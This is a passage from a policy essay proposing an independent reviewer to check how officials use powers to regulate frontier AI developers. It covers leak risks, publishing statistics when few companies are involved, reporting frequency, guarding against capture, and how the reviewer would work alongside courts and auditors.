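Companies will worry that the reviewer could leak trade secrets, and governments will worry about spies. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. The reviewer would hold much less than that, but competitors and foreign governments would still want a list of who is training what, and on how many chips. Staff should read the most sensitive records on the provider's or regulator's premises and take away only notes. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which findings will be public, confidential or classified, because security classifications tend to expand when nobody has defined them. Sastry and colleagues describe systems that might reveal only whether a computation complied with the rules, which may eventually reduce the risk. Legislators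 should weigh the remaining risk of a leak against the risk of leaving officials unchecked.

A reviewer might also help cloud companies keep foreign customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that customers may distrust providers in countries with oversight schemes, since governments have strong incentives to misuse the access these schemes give them. A public count of how often officials used foreign customers' records, checked by someone outside the government, would reassure those customers more than a promise would.

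Publishing statistics is difficult when few companies are involved. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a table of runs by size could identify each company. But the most important figures concern officials, and a figure such as "four of 60 uses were outside the law's purpose" reveals nothing about any company. The reviewer could publish other figures in broad bands and give the exact ones to a legislative committee. Having few company reports also makes the work easier, because the reviewer can read them all. If officials hardly use the power, the reviewer's own report can be short. Anderson's review of a citizenship power that ministers had not used that year was only 17 pages long.

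Annual reports can also lag behind the technology, because a developer may release several models between reports. The regulator should therefore publish basic counts every three months, and the reviewer should be free to issue an urgent report at any time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish how long they take to build systems and how long they take to check them. The reviewer could similarly publish how often officials change the rule and how long it takes to review each change. If officials change the rule every four months and a review takes a year, legislators should slow the changes or hire more reviewers.

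Capture is a harder problem. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that pay for their own evaluation with the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The legislature should fund the reviewer from general taxation and set the budget for several years, so that ministers cannot cut it in response to a critical report. Capture by government is more subtle. The reviewer should stay out of discussions about decisions they will later review, unlike Hall, who attended meetings on which groups to ban. Advisers from outside government may notice problems that the reviewer has come to overlook, but no appointment rule can guarantee that a reviewer will think independently.

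A reviewer meant to check expansion may also recommend it, as Anderson did when he advised ministers to restore the relocation of terrorism suspects. The law should allow such advice, because if developers begin training dangerous models below the threshold, the reviewer may be the first outsider with good evidence of it. But the law should require any proposal for expansion to state whether it serves the original purpose, how many more companies it would cover and why a narrower change would not work. The legislature should then vote on the proposal separately, so that the reviewer's approval cannot replace the debate.

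Courts and auditors already do some of this work, but neither would catch the tax inspectors in the example. A customer who never learns that officials shared his records cannot sue over it, and the auditors that Illinois requires will examine developers, not the state. The reviewer should use the findings of courts and auditors instead of repeating their checks, and send evidence of unlawful conduct to prosecutors or to the people affected when secrecy allows. Where an inspector general already audits the regulator, the two offices should agree each January on who will examine what, so that officials don't produce the same files twice.
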